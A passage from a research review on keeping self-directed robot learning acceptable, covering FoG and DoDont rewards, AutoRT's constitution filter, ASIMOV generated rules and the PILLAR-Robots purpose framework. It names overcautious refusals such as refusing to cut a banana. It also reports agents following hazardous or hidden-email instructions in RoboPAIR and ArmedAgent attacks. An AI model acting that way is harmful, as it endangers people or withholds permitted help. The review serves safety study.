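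When the agent receives only images, FoG uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. CLIP compares each image with two sentences, one about a two-legged robot that flips over and one about a robot that stands normally. The score is 1 if the image is closer to the second. The robot may do something that neither sentence describes, such as drag itself along on its face, but the score still depends only on which sentence is closer. FoG resembles a constraint fixed in advance in that nobody watches the training and objects to what the robot does.

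In the image-based cheetah task, METRA flipped in over 70% of episodes and DoDont in over 35%. A variant of DoDont that used CLIP to label the video frames flipped in 50%. FoG had the lowest rate and covered about as much ground as these three. An agent that received CLIP's score as its only reward avoided flips, but only because it hardly moved. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment three times, so small differences between methods would mean little, but the drop from METRA's rate to FoG's is large.

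A model can also judge qualities that would be hard to put into a formula. The researchers asked for a "twisted" humanoid, then showed ten people pairs of videos without saying which method had made them. The participants chose FoG's humanoid as the more twisted one 90% of the time. For a running posture, they chose FoG's 70% of the time. People were needed to check the model's judgement here, but not in the flipping experiment, where the simulator could count flips.

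### The colour of the ground

DoDont's failure in the cheetah task came from its classifier. The floor changes colour from one end to the other so that an agent given only images can tell where it is. The classifier used the floor's colour to separate good videos from bad ones and relied little on the robot's posture. It then gave high scores to flips that were absent from its training videos.

Yang and colleagues had trained the classifier until it was more than 97% accurate, but that accuracy did not reveal the problem. With eight videos, many differences besides posture can separate the two groups. A better check would be to show the classifier the same flip on floors of several colours and see whether the score changes.

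The comparison is somewhat unfair to DoDont. Its designers had anticipated the shortcut and used a plain floor for the classifier, while the policy received exact positions instead of images. Yang and colleagues gave both the classifier and the policy images of the coloured floor, because FoG works under those conditions. A household robot would probably face conditions closer to theirs, since its designers can't control how the house looks.

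Colour was the right cue in another experiment. To keep robots out of a hazardous area, Yang and colleagues used CLIP to judge whether the ground was, for example, yellow-orange or green-blue. FoG's robots clearly favoured the safe side. The same cue can therefore be correct for one rule and misleading for another, and a classifier trained on a few examples cannot determine which rule the designer meant.

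HaSD's reward model could also learn a wrong cue, but the person continues to compare behaviours during training. If the model began to reward flips on green ground, such flips would become common and appear in later comparisons, where the person could reject them. DoDont, by contrast, freezes its classifier before the agent starts to learn.

For the hazardous areas, a hand-coded score worked best. It gave 1 on the safe side and 0 on the other, and the cheetah avoided the hazardous side perfectly. Kim and colleagues had found the same in their own tests. In both papers, a hand-coded reward for running without flipping did badly. Kim and colleagues think its two parts conflicted, because a body that starts to run sometimes tilts enough to trigger the penalty for flipping. So when a boundary is a line on the floor, a designer can write it down, and a learned judge only adds mistakes. The case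 for a learned judge is stronger when the rule concerns posture or manner.

### Adding a penalty or multiplying by a score

HaSD and FoG combine diversity and acceptability in different ways. Suppose a safe step earns a diversity reward of 1 and a human reward of 0. A hazardous step earns a diversity reward of 2, because it leads somewhere new, and a human reward of −3.

| Step | HaSD's sum | FoG's product, correct score | FoG's product, wrong score |
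|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Hazardous | 2 − 3α | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |

HaSD's sum is higher for the hazardous step when 2 − 3α is greater than 1, or equivalently when α is below 1/3. At α = 0.2, for example, the hazardous step earns 1.4. If the agent later finds a hazard with a diversity reward of 5, even α = 1 is too small, since 5 − 3 = 2. A designer who fixes α in advance therefore has to guess the largest diversity reward a hazard will bring.

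FoG multiplies the diversity reward by the score, so a score of 0 removes the incentive however large that reward is. If a hazardous step wrongly scores 1, nothing else discourages it, and it earns twice as much as the safe step. If the score is inverted at random with probability b, the hazardous step earns 2b on average and the safe one 1 − b, so the safe step earns more as long as b is below 1/3. Yang and colleagues tested random errors and found that the agent flipped over more often as b rose, while the ground it covered stayed about the same. If the error is consistent, such as approving every flip on green ground, a low error rate doesn't keep the safe step ahead, because the agent can learn to go where the score is wrong.

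A score of 0 also removes the reward without adding a penalty, so the agent can still gain by crossing a hazard on the way to somewhere else. Suppose the agent has ten steps. It can cross the hazard in two steps and then take eight safe steps that earn 1 each, or it can go around, taking four sideways steps that earn nothing and six that earn 1 each. FoG's product gives 8 for crossing and 6 for the detour. HaSD's sum gives 2(2 − 3α) + 8 for crossing and 6 for the detour, so the detour scores higher once α is above 1. Where even a brief visit could cause an accident, a designer would need a penalty or a barrier.

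Setting the score to 0 can also discourage exploration too much. When Yang and colleagues trained a four-legged robot not to flip, a score of 0 for flipped states brought flips below 20% but left the robot near its starting point. With a score of 0.1, the robot stopped flipping entirely and explored much further. The small reward may have let it learn from its early attempts, when it could hardly move without falling over. In the cheetah task, however, raising the score for flipped states to 0.5 and then 0.8 led to more flips.

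The difficulty grows with the number of rules. Yang and colleagues asked the cheetah to avoid both flipping and the right-hand side of the track, and scored an image 1 only when CLIP judged that it satisfied both requests. The cheetah stopped flipping but did not avoid the right-hand side at all. They report that with several requests an agent may satisfy one and ignore the others, or stop moving. If an untrained robot satisfies each of five independent rules half the time, it satisfies all five in about 3% of its steps and gets no reward for the rest.

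## Written rules for tasks that a robot proposes: AutoRT

If a robot states its goals in words, a designer can write rules about them and have a model check each goal before the robot moves. In *AutoRT*, Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024) did this at Google DeepMind with robots that drove around offices, kitchens and cafeterias and proposed their own tasks. They call the rules a robot constitution and instruct a language model to follow them when it proposes or judges tasks.

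AutoRT was built to collect training data, so its robots generate and select goals but do not learn from them during collection. The researchers later trained a separate control model, RT-1, on the recordings, and its successes at wiping rose from one in ten attempts to three in ten.

### From camera image to task

Each robot has one arm on a mobile base and a camera on its head. An episode goes as follows:

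1. The robot drives to a spot near some objects, inside a boundary that the staff have set.
2. A vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, writes a description of the scene and names five objects in it.
3. A language model reads the description and the constitution, then proposes between three and ten tasks.
4. A second query goes through the list. For each task, the model either names a way to carry it out or rejects it and gives a reason. AutoRT picks one of the accepted tasks at random.
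5. The robot attempts the task, AutoRT scores how much the recording differs from earlier ones, and the robot starts again.

AutoRT has three ways to carry out a task. A simple script can pick up an object, a learned model called RT-2 can follow short instructions such as "close drawer", and a person can steer the arm by remote control. AutoRT samples one of the three for each episode and adapts the proposer's prompt to it.

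Over seven months, 53 robots in four buildings recorded about 77,000 episodes with more than 6,650 different instructions.

| What controlled the arm | Episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 73,293 | 21% |
| Human operator | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% |

Ahn and colleagues also used safeguards outside the language model. Each robot paused if the force on its joints exceeded a threshold, and it had a physical stop button. Unless a barrier surrounded the robots, at least one person had to keep all of them in sight. One person usually watched three to five mobile robots or up to eight stationary ones. Staff also removed dangerous objects from the rooms, and human operators checked each task before performing it.

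### Four kinds of rule

The foundational rules adapt the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. A robot may not injure a human being, must protect itself, and must obey orders, in that order of priority. Asimov put obedience above self-protection, but Ahn and colleagues swapped the two because people were likely to ask for tasks that could damage the robots. They also dropped Asimov's clause against allowing harm through inaction, since their robots could do little to prevent such harm.

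Safety rules forbid tasks that involve living things, sharp objects or electrical objects. Embodiment rules reflect the limits of the robot's body, so it must not lift anything heavier than a book or attempt a task that needs two arms. The last kind, the guidance rule, steers proposals towards an optional human command, such as "collect gardening tasks", without forbidding any. In a test with 75 tasks per prompt, it raised the share of tasks that fitted the command from 28% to 61%.

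The wording leaves a lot to interpretation, and the 14 worked examples in the filter's prompt don't make clear how strictly to apply the rules. Taken literally, the ban on tasks involving living things rules out gardening, which the researchers asked for. In one example, the approved task is watering a plant from a kettle. In another, it is putting beans into a coffee grinder, which breaks the rule on electrical objects unless the grinder is hand-operated.

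### An ordinary sample

To test the filter, Ahn and colleagues labelled all 259 tasks that the language model proposed in 64 scenes. They counted a task as unsuitable if it was unsafe or the robot could not do it.

| | Accepted by the filter | Rejected by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable tasks (228) | 200 | 28 |
| Unsuitable tasks (31) | 14 | 17 |

The filter caught 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks, a recall of 55%. With so few cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 71%. Filtering raised the share of acceptable tasks only from 88% to 93%. Of the 45 tasks the filter rejected, 28 were acceptable. Ahn and colleagues prefer rejecting too many tasks to rejecting too few, and an unnecessary rejection does little harm here because the robot can propose something else.

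All 14 misses occurred when AutoRT was proposing tasks for human operators. The proposer's prompt for those episodes excludes "boring pick and place" and specifies complex, creative and dexterous motions. The researchers attribute the misses to this demand for variety. The filter's prompt may have contributed, because it describes the operator option only as asking a human for help, so the model can easily assign a doubtful task to operators. If some of the 17 correct rejections came from other episodes, the filter's recall on tasks for operators was below 55%.

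The operators rejected all 14 tasks. But operators handled only 4% of AutoRT's episodes, and they read each task because they had to perform it. If a designer replaced them with a control model that could attempt equally varied tasks, the robot might begin a task that nobody had read. The supervisor would still watch, but might have to recognise the problem from the movement of one arm among several.

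### Scenes arranged to cause trouble

The researchers also set up five scenes with things the robot should leave alone, including lifelike toy animals, sharp items and people. They compared three prompts for the proposer: one with the constitution, one with no rules, and one that asked for tasks similar to "pick pen and poke person". They then ran the proposals through the filter with and without the constitution. "Suitable" again means both safe and feasible.

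| Proposer's prompt | Suitable proposals | Unsuitable ones caught without rules in the filter | Unsuitable ones caught with rules in the filter | Suitable share after filtering with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for bad tasks | 13 of 49 (27%) | 4 of 36 (11%) | 34 of 36 (94%) | 13 of 15 (87%) |
| No rules | 9 of 50 (18%) | 12 of 41 (29%) | 35 of 41 (85%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Constitution | 35 of 50 (70%) | 2 of 15 (13%) | 10 of 15 (67%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |

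The July 2024 version of the paper gives 26/39 where this table has 10 of 15. Both round to 67%, but 26/39 does not fit the paper's other counts. The filter accepted 30 of the 50 proposals, and 25 of those were suitable, so it accepted 5 of the 15 unsuitable proposals and rejected the other 10. The 26/39 is probably a copying error, because the same fraction appears one row up in the neighbouring column, where it correctly gives the
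 share of suitable proposals after filtering without rules.

Adding the written rules, called the constitution, to the proposer's prompt raised the share of proposed tasks that were suitable from 18% to 70%. The rules made a similar difference in the filter, although the version without them still had the worked examples, some of which show a task being rejected for violating a named rule.

Ahn and colleagues report the best results when both the proposer's prompt and the filter included the constitution. Among the runs whose filter included it, this one left the most suitable tasks, 25, compared with 13 when the prompt asked for bad tasks. When only the proposer's prompt included the constitution, 26 suitable tasks passed the filter, but so did more unsuitable ones. Even with the constitution at both steps, one in six accepted tasks was unsuitable, a slightly larger share than when the prompt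 asked for bad tasks.

The filter also applied its rules inconsistently. It rejected picking up a fire extinguisher because the object was too heavy, but approved rotating it to read the label.

### Two checks with the same blind spots

Two checks fail independently if the second is as likely to catch a bad task that the first missed as it is to catch any other bad task. In the adversarial scenes, when the proposer had no rules, the filter with rules missed 6 of 41 unsuitable tasks, or 15%. When the proposer also had the rules, it still proposed 15 unsuitable tasks. The filter missed five of these, compared with about two expected at the 15% rate.

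One possible reason is that the constitution removes the easy cases first. A proposer instructed to avoid sharp objects will seldom suggest cutting something with a knife, so the bad tasks that remain are harder to recognise. A second language-model query with the same rules is likely to miss them too. The rules don't mention hot liquids, for example, so a task involving a full kettle might pass both steps.

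The two checks also depend on the same description of the room. The filter's prompt, as printed in the paper, contains the rules, the worked examples and the proposed tasks, but no description of the scene. If the vision-language model's description leaves out a knife on a tray, the proposer may suggest "move the tray", and the filter will have no information about the knife. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that perception errors can spread through the system in this way.

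These samples are too small to establish that the filter's recall fell. If its true recall were the same for proposals made with and without the constitution, a gap as large as the one between 10 of 15 and 35 of 41 would appear about 12% of the time. A gap as large as the one between 10 of 15 and 34 of 36 would appear only about 2% of the time, but that comparison includes tasks such as poking a person with a pen, which are unusually easy to reject. Both calculations treat the proposals as independent, yet in the one scene whose tasks the researchers list, five of the ten tasks involve the same pair of scissors.

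A larger test would need roughly 90 unsuitable proposals from each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop from 85% to 67%. Since 30% of the constitution-guided proposals were unsuitable, that prompt would have to produce about 300 proposals, preferably from many more scenes. Researchers could also have a different model, with separately written rules and a view of the scene, check the same proposals. If it caught most of the tasks that AutoRT's filter missed, the problem would lie in what AutoRT's two checks share. If it missed them too, the tasks might simply be hard to judge.

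A force limit or a stop button can fail as well, but not because a language model misread a rule.

### Rules generated from pictures: ASIMOV

AutoRT's constitution has nine short rules, written by people who could not think of everything that might go wrong in an office. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) has models write the rules from examples instead. It also introduces the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model can recognise undesirable actions.

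The procedure starts with an ordinary picture of a home or office. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro describes a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator edits it into the picture. Gemini then generates several situations and instructions for the new picture, some desirable and some not, and writes rules against the undesirable ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". The situation matters because picking up the chainsaw may be appropriate for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the table.

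Another part of the benchmark uses 338,265 injury cases that American hospitals recorded in 2023. Gemini turned them into questions such as whether to leave a freshly mopped school corridor without warning signs. A third part contains ethical dilemmas, including some from science fiction. People supplied 1,140 labels for the validation questions.

To build a constitution, a program goes through the generated rules and adds each one only if it says something new and does not conflict with the rest. The researchers then amend the rules automatically:

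1. A language model invents a situation in which following the rule would give a bad result.
2. It rewrites the rule to cover that situation.
3. It repeats both steps until it finds no more such situations or reaches a set number of rounds.

For Asimov's First Law, the model generated an example of a robot that refuses to perform life-saving surgery because it may not injure a human being. The amended law tells the robot to minimise harm. This handles the surgery better, but it replaces a fixed prohibition with a judgement about harm. A kitchen robot can follow "never touch the knife" without predicting anything. If the rule becomes "touch the knife only when this minimises harm", the robot has to compare possible harms and can get the comparison wrong.

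### How well the constitutions worked

The researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Pro whether each instruction violated a constitution. When they gave it no constitution, they asked whether the instruction was undesirable. The alignment rate is the share of answers that matched the benchmark's labels, and random guessing gives about 50%. In a second test, they told the model to reverse its ideas of good and bad but still follow any constitution it received.

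| Constitution | Length in characters | Alignment, normal | Alignment, values reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Nine principles from the AI company Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% |
| Nine principles, amended ten times | 8,021 | 87.9% | 74.0% |
| 32 rules from pictures | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
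| 32 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 66,803 | 85.7% | 76.9% |
| 128 rules from pictures | 12,520 | 85.6% | 63.4% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |
| 128 rules from science fiction | 17,413 | 83.9% | 79.6% |

Sermanet and colleagues report a top alignment rate of 84.3%, the average of the two columns for the longest constitution here. In normal use, that constitution beat having none by only 4.1 percentage points. A three-word constitution, "Do no harm", reached 86.3%. The model's existing judgement therefore accounts for most of the result, and some generated rules lowered the alignment rate.

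Written rules made much more difference when the researchers reversed the model's values. Long, specific constitutions generally held up better because a rule against leaving a fenced area doesn't depend on the model's idea of harm, as "do no harm" does. But the comparison with no constitution exaggerates the benefit, because the model without one had to say what was undesirable just after being told to reverse its answer.

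Amending helped the generated rules and Anthropic's principles but lowered both scores for the Three Laws. It also made the constitutions very long, and the best one has roughly 50,000 words, which would take more than three hours to read. Sermanet and colleagues defend written constitutions partly because people can inspect and edit them, and they recommend careful human review before use. A set of 32 science-fiction rules that they amended twice might be more practical, since it has 12,545 characters and averages 82.3%.

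Humans need to review the generated rules because some are odd. One forbids touching door handles without adult supervision, which might suit a hospital but would confine a household robot to one room. In a live demonstration, a model correctly rejected using a knife on a hand, but it also refused to let someone cut a banana on the grounds that the banana was fragile.

The alignment rate is also a poor guide to how many bad tasks a filter would catch. By the same measure, AutoRT's filter judged 217 of its 259 ordinary tasks correctly, or 84%, even though it missed almost half of the unsuitable ones. A filter that accepted every task would have scored 88%.

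A smaller ASIMOV test has the opposite weakness. All its commands are bad, so a checker that rejected everything would score 100%. The test uses seven driving commands from *RoboPAIR*, a study of attacks that trick robot-controlling models into dangerous actions. The model caught all seven with any of several constitutions. It also caught them without one when the researchers had it reason step by step and warned it about trickery.

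Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would inspect every command sent to the robot's body and would be hard for a user to reach or alter. They did not build it. Physical separation would protect it from tampering, but if it used the same model and constitution as the main system, it could still make the same mistakes.

### Newer models and newer tests

Google's newer robot models score higher on Google's own tests of safety judgment, but it is hard to say by how much, because the tests have changed along with the models. In March 2025, *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reported that a version of Gemini 2.0 adapted for robots did about as well on ASIMOV as the general model. Adding a constitution improved the results.

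ASIMOV-2.0 followed in September, with *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025). It adds videos in which a danger develops and tests of whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot body. These limits resemble AutoRT's embodiment rules. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each broke at least 30% of such constraints. The ASIMOV-2.0 researchers trained a model to reason about safety, and it did better than existing models, but they say it still falls short of industrial standards, which specify how reliable a safety function must be.

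Google reports that its 2026 models do better. Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, a vendor's summary of the April release, reports gains over Gemini 3.0 Flash of 6% on written injury scenarios and 10% on videos. In July, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced that ER 2 outperformed ER 1.6 and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when somebody came close and resumed work once the area was clear. Google DeepMind still warns, in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, that its detection of people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

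*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark introduced in the same release. It tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. AutoRT's filter had to make the same decisions in 2024. A good score would be encouraging for such a filter, but it would not show whether the model can find faults in proposals that have already passed through the same rules.

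### Recognising a hazard and refusing to act

A model that recognises a danger when asked about it may still follow an instruction that involves that danger. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several household simulations in which this happened. In SafeAgentBench, which has 450 hazardous tasks, agents rejected only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. In AGENTSAFE, even models that perceived hazards well almost never refused such instructions.

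Those benchmarks date from 2024 and 2025, but *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes similar problems with much newer models. In a test called ArmedAgent, coding agents controlled a robot arm in 36 tasks that involved users unaware of the danger, malicious users, or harmful instructions hidden in material such as emails. Human judges found that the attacks succeeded in 72–94% of cases with models from the GPT-6 series, and the models never refused.

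In a separate experiment, Grover asked a model only to say beforehand whether it would carry out an instruction. It declined all 15 hazardous instructions and none of the 15 harmless ones. With a sample this small, the model's true rate of accepting hazardous instructions could be as high as 18%, and the two experiments used different tasks. Still, the difference in results favours AutoRT's approach, which uses a separate query to check whether the robot should attempt a task, over relying on a model to refuse a task it is already carrying out.

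In IS-Bench, another simulation in the review, prompting agents to think through the risks during the task also made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks. Some newer benchmarks therefore test for responses between obedience and refusal. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) scores a robot's decisions about whether to ask a question, proceed under added constraints, recover from a failure or call a person. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gives the robot a written policy for abstaining, for example when it cannot see the requested object or when the instruction could refer to several things. AutoRT's filter could only reject "move the tray", pass it to a human operator or assign it to the robot. Its prompt did not include the option to ask a question or add a condition, such as taking the knife off first.

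Adding such options helps only if the model has identified the hazard. *SayDo* (2026) uses ordinary instructions that do not mention the hazard, so the model has to find it in the scene. AutoRT's filter receives the proposed task but not the scene, so nothing in its input would justify rejecting the task.

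## Goals derived from a user's purpose: the PILLAR-Robots framework

AutoRT's written rules mostly specify which tasks the robot should avoid. PILLAR-Robots, an EU-funded research project, instead aims to build robots that can work out from a person's purpose which goals are worth inventing and practising, even in rooms their designers have never seen.

Baldassarre and colleagues set out the idea in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, which they later revised and retitled *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots*. The problem in the new title is that the freedom a robot needs to learn unforeseen skills also lets it learn things that nobody wants.

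### Purposes, needs and missions

A purpose is what a designer or user wants from the robot, in that person's own terms. It can be a single result, a class of results (such as anything involving fruit handling), or something to avoid, such as breaking things. The robot's internal counterpart of a purpose is called a desire, a technical term that doesn't imply feelings. A 2025 revision of the paper mostly uses "robot purpose" instead, but "desire" is easier to distinguish from the person's purpose.

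A need is a desire that the designer builds in, such as keeping the battery charged or collecting pictures of fruit to train the robot's own image classifier. A mission is a desire that the robot learns from a user, such as having the fruit sorted into different containers. Needs can lead to missions, because a designer can build in a need to talk to users and find out what they want.

Baldassarre and colleagues suggest treating safety and ethical constraints as needs, often with a higher priority than any mission. A user could then change the robot's mission without changing the constraints.

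The robot may also create its own missions to support its existing desires. For example, if it has to reach the kitchen, it might adopt the mission of learning to open doors. This mission doesn't match any person's purpose, so people can judge it only by whether it helps with something they want. Learning to open doors also enables the robot to enter a forbidden room by opening its door.

### Sorting fruit in two kitchens

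Desires do not refer to any particular place, so the robot turns them into concrete goals for each domain, meaning its surroundings and its own body. Nobody has to write these goals for it. Suppose its mission is to have the fruit sorted into different containers. In a kitchen with bananas, pineapples, a basket and a case, the goal could be to have the bananas in the basket and the pineapples in the case. In another kitchen, it could be to have apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

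A desire is aligned with a purpose when both correspond to the same states of the world in every domain. Baldassarre and colleagues call this triangular alignment because it connects the person, the robot and the domain.

This is demanding because it must hold "in every domain". Suppose each kitchen has two pieces of fruit and two containers, and the owner wants every piece in a container and no container holding two kinds. Two of the four ways to put both pieces into containers keep the kinds apart. The robot, however, has learned that no container should hold two colours. In a kitchen with a yellow banana and a brown pineapple, it accepts the same two arrangements as the owner, so the mistake would not show. In a kitchen with a green apple and a green pear, it accepts all four, including the two that mix the kinds.

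### The definition in symbols

Let S_d be the set of states that domain d can be in. Let e_h(s) be the person's internal description of state s, and e_r(s) the robot's. The purpose P_h is a set of descriptions that satisfy the person, and the desire P_r is a set that satisfies the robot's own test. In simplified notation, the goals in domain d are then

G_h,d = {s ∈ S_d : e_h(s) ∈ P_h} and G_r,d = {s ∈ S_d : e_r(s) ∈ P_r},

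and the desire is aligned if G_h,d = G_r,d for every d.

Each description combines two steps, observing the state and encoding the observation. The robot in the example saw the fruit correctly but encoded it by colour. Another robot might understand how the fruit should be sorted but fail to see a pear behind the pot.

The definition is a standard to aim for. A tester can show that a robot fails to meet it by finding a state on which the person and the robot disagree, but cannot show that a robot meets it, because a real kitchen has far too many states to compare and the definition covers every kitchen. The definition also covers only states, not how the robot reaches them, so a robot that throws the pears across the room onto the plate still counts as aligned.

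The full version gives each description a utility, a number for how desirable it is. Utilities below zero mark things to avoid.

The framework also distinguishes between a user who needs only one good result and a user who wants the robot to be ready for any request of a certain kind, which requires it to master as many of the goal states as possible. Suppose the robot can produce one of the two sorted arrangements 90% of the time and the other 30% of the time. Its score is 0.9, the higher of the two rates, if the user just wants the fruit sorted, and 0.6, their average, if the user may later ask for either arrangement. An agent that sets its own goals is more useful to the second kind of user, because it can practise the whole range before anyone makes a request.

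### Matching desires to purposes

Baldassarre and colleagues describe three ways to match a desire to a purpose. The designer can build the desire in, which works only if the designer has understood the purpose correctly. The user can state the purpose in language, but the user and the robot may understand the words differently. They may disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit, for example, and settling many such cases could take a lot of feedback. The robot can also infer the purpose from examples of results the user liked, but a few examples rarely determine a rule, as with the robot that sorted by colour. The classifier in DoDont failed in the same way when it learned the colour of the floor instead of posture.

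### Grounding desires in goals

Even with a correct desire, the robot has to form a goal for the particular room it is in, which the researchers call grounding. They suggest that the robot detect the objects around it, decide which ones matter to the desire, and generate candidate arrangements. In the second kitchen it would have to recognise the plate as something that can hold pears. A concept of a container broad enough to include the plate may also include the owner's handbag. Putting the apples in the handbag and the pears on the plate sorts the fruit into different containers, but few owners would want it. To prevent this within the framework, someone would have to anticipate the problem and add a second purpose that assigns negative utility to touching personal belongings.

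### Arbitrating between desires

A robot with several desires needs a way to choose between them when they conflict. One option is a strict order, in which the robot satisfies safety before anything else. Another is to choose at random, with better odds for desires that matter more:

Prob(i) = exp(β · π_i · U_i) / Σ_j exp(β · π_j · U_j).

Here π_i is the priority of desire i, U_i is its current utility, and β sets how strongly the robot favours the desire with the highest π · U. If a safety need has π · U = 5, a mission has 2, and β is 1, the robot attends to the mission about 5% of the time even though safety is more pressing. This randomness may be harmless when choosing between two chores, but a safety need should not depend on chance, so a strict order suits it better.

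When the robot can pursue several desires at once, it can add up their utilities, each multiplied by the desire's priority. As with HaSD's sum, a large enough gain can outweigh any fixed penalty.

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate arbitration with eight hypothetical trials. A robot's mission to visit a person during the day has priority 10, and its need to recharge has priority 2. It visits the person in both daytime trials and neglects its battery. At night the mission has no value, so the robot goes to the charger, but on one trip it passes the person and disturbs their sleep. The user then lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives night visits a negative utility. In the remaining trials, the robot visits by day, recharges when it needs to, and stays away at night.

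The effect of the priorities depends on the scale of the utilities. At priorities of 10 and 2, the robot prefers charging to a visit only if the utility of charging is more than five times as high, and at 5 and 2, only if it is more than two and a half times as high. If both utilities had a maximum of 1, the robot would neglect its battery in both cases. A user who adjusts these numbers at home would have to discover the scale by trial and error, and would find each mistake only after the robot had made it. That is tolerable if the mistake leads to a flat battery or a disturbed nap, but not if it causes a fire.

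### Learning a purpose from rewards

The first of two experiments tests whether a robot can learn a purpose from the results that its user rewards. *Purpose-driven Open-Ended Learning* (Morelli, Romero and colleagues, 2025) builds on H-GRAIL, a layered system that discovers goals and practises them out of curiosity. It adds a second source of motivation that represents the user's purpose. When the agent chooses what to practise, it favours goals that share features with previously rewarded states, even if those goals have not yet earned any reward themselves.

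In the fruit example, a reward for putting apples in the pot would make the robot more likely to try putting pears on the plate and less likely to repeatedly open and close a drawer.

They tested the system in a two-dimensional grid world and on a real robot, with several domains in each, and compared it with a version driven by curiosity alone. The version with the purpose collected more of the rewards that mattered to the user and could still discover new things by itself. Its advantage was greatest where there were many distracting goals. This fits the reason for giving robots purposes, since a curious robot loses much more time in a cluttered house than in a bare laboratory.

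Favouring similar goals could also lead a robot towards a hazard. For the kitchen robot, "heat the towel" involves the same action and hob as "heat the plate". If the owner rewards the robot for a warm plate, the bias makes it more likely to try heating the towel. A similar problem arose in OMNI, where practice on favoured tasks also taught the agent their disfavoured variations.

### Learning a purpose from speech

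In the other experiment, Cartoni and colleagues had the user state the purpose aloud. Their method, POEL, is the form of shaping described at the start. Software transcribes the speech, an object detector lists what is on the table, and a language model picks the listed objects that matter to the purpose.

POEL builds on LEXA, a learning system with two policies. One explores and is rewarded where several predictors disagree about what will happen next. The other learns to reproduce scenes from stored pictures, which serve as its goals. POEL changes the exploring policy's reward to a sum of three equal parts. The first is LEXA's reward for novelty. The second is 1 when the gripper is within 15 centimetres of a relevant object, and the third is 1 when that object is at least 5 centimetres above its starting height.

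The simulated robot arm had three cubes and two boxes around it. Its purpose was "learn to manipulate blue objects" in some runs and the same for green objects in others, while the red cube was always a distraction. The researchers then tested it on 24 goals:

| Type of goal | Number | Result with a purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Take up a posture | 6 | Similar to LEXA |
| Reach the blue or green cube | 2 | Better for the relevant cube |
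| Push the blue or green cube to a target | 8 | Better for the relevant cube |
| Put the blue or green cube in a box | 8 | Learned for the relevant cube, while the other systems did not even start to learn it |

The other systems were LEXA itself and the researchers' own version of ALAN, a successor to LEXA whose code is not available. ALAN also starts the gripper near objects, but regardless of what the user wants.

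The result for boxes is the most informative because the added rewards cover only approaching and lifting, and don't involve boxes. The purpose led the arm to the right cube often enough for it to learn the rest through its own goals, which is the division of labour the framework proposes. The evidence is thin, though, with three training runs for each condition and nine for LEXA.

The language model's task was also easy, because finding the blue objects in a list only required matching a colour. For "Sort the fruit", it would have to recognise that the pot and the plate matter as well as the pears.

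### What remains untested

Both experiments tested whether a purpose makes learning more useful. The parts of the framework meant to prevent harm, including purposes with negative utility and built-in safety needs that take priority over missions, seem to be untested. The battery scenario illustrates how those parts should work. The 2025 revision lists getting several robots to serve one purpose together as future work.

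Measuring alignment as the framework defines it requires more than counting rewards collected or tasks completed. A researcher could teach a robot to sort fruit in one kitchen, then show it many arrangements in another. The share of arrangements on which the robot's own test disagrees with the owner's judgement would be a direct estimate of misalignment. To test the safety needs, the researcher could put a glass between the pears and the plate, give the robot a built-in need not to break things, and keep raising the priority of the mission. If the robot strictly ranks the need above the mission, the need should hold at any priority setting, but if it adds the two together, the need should fail once the mission's priority is high enough.

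### Four difficulties with full alignment

In the later paper *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier and other members of the project, including Duro and Santucci from the framework paper, question whether alignment should be the aim. They first consider building robots that are moral agents and choose for themselves to follow moral standards. They reject this because it might require something like consciousness, and because such a robot could still arrive at values that differ from ours.

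The alternative is to give the robot a set of values. They see the four difficulties mentioned earlier with this approach: who chooses the values, which ones to include, how they change, and how to encode them. They conclude that incidents of misalignment will keep occurring, and that even a robot that behaves almost as people want might learn something unacceptable. Designers should therefore stop trying to maximise alignment and ask under what conditions the remaining misalignment is acceptable.

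They use a playground as a comparison. Children will fall whatever the designer does, so the designer keeps the climbing frame low, the ground soft and the edges round to make accidents rare and minor.

### Limited, justified and open to revision

The EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the residual risk, which remains after all precautions, is acceptable. Van Lier and colleagues point out that the act does not fully settle what "acceptable" means, and they propose three conditions.

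The risk must be limited. Whether it is depends on its probability and severity, how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm can be undone, and whether many small risks add up to a large one. A low probability does not make a catastrophic risk acceptable, but a fairly frequent fault may be tolerable if it is easy to repair.

The risk must also be justified to the people who bear it. A robot that endangers only a few people may still be unacceptable if all of them are cleaners who had no say. Wide use does not prove that people have accepted the risk, because they may lack information or alternatives.

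Finally, the judgement must stay open to revision. Playground equipment that was safe when it was built has started to burn children as summers have become hotter.

To apply these conditions, they would introduce robots in four stages:

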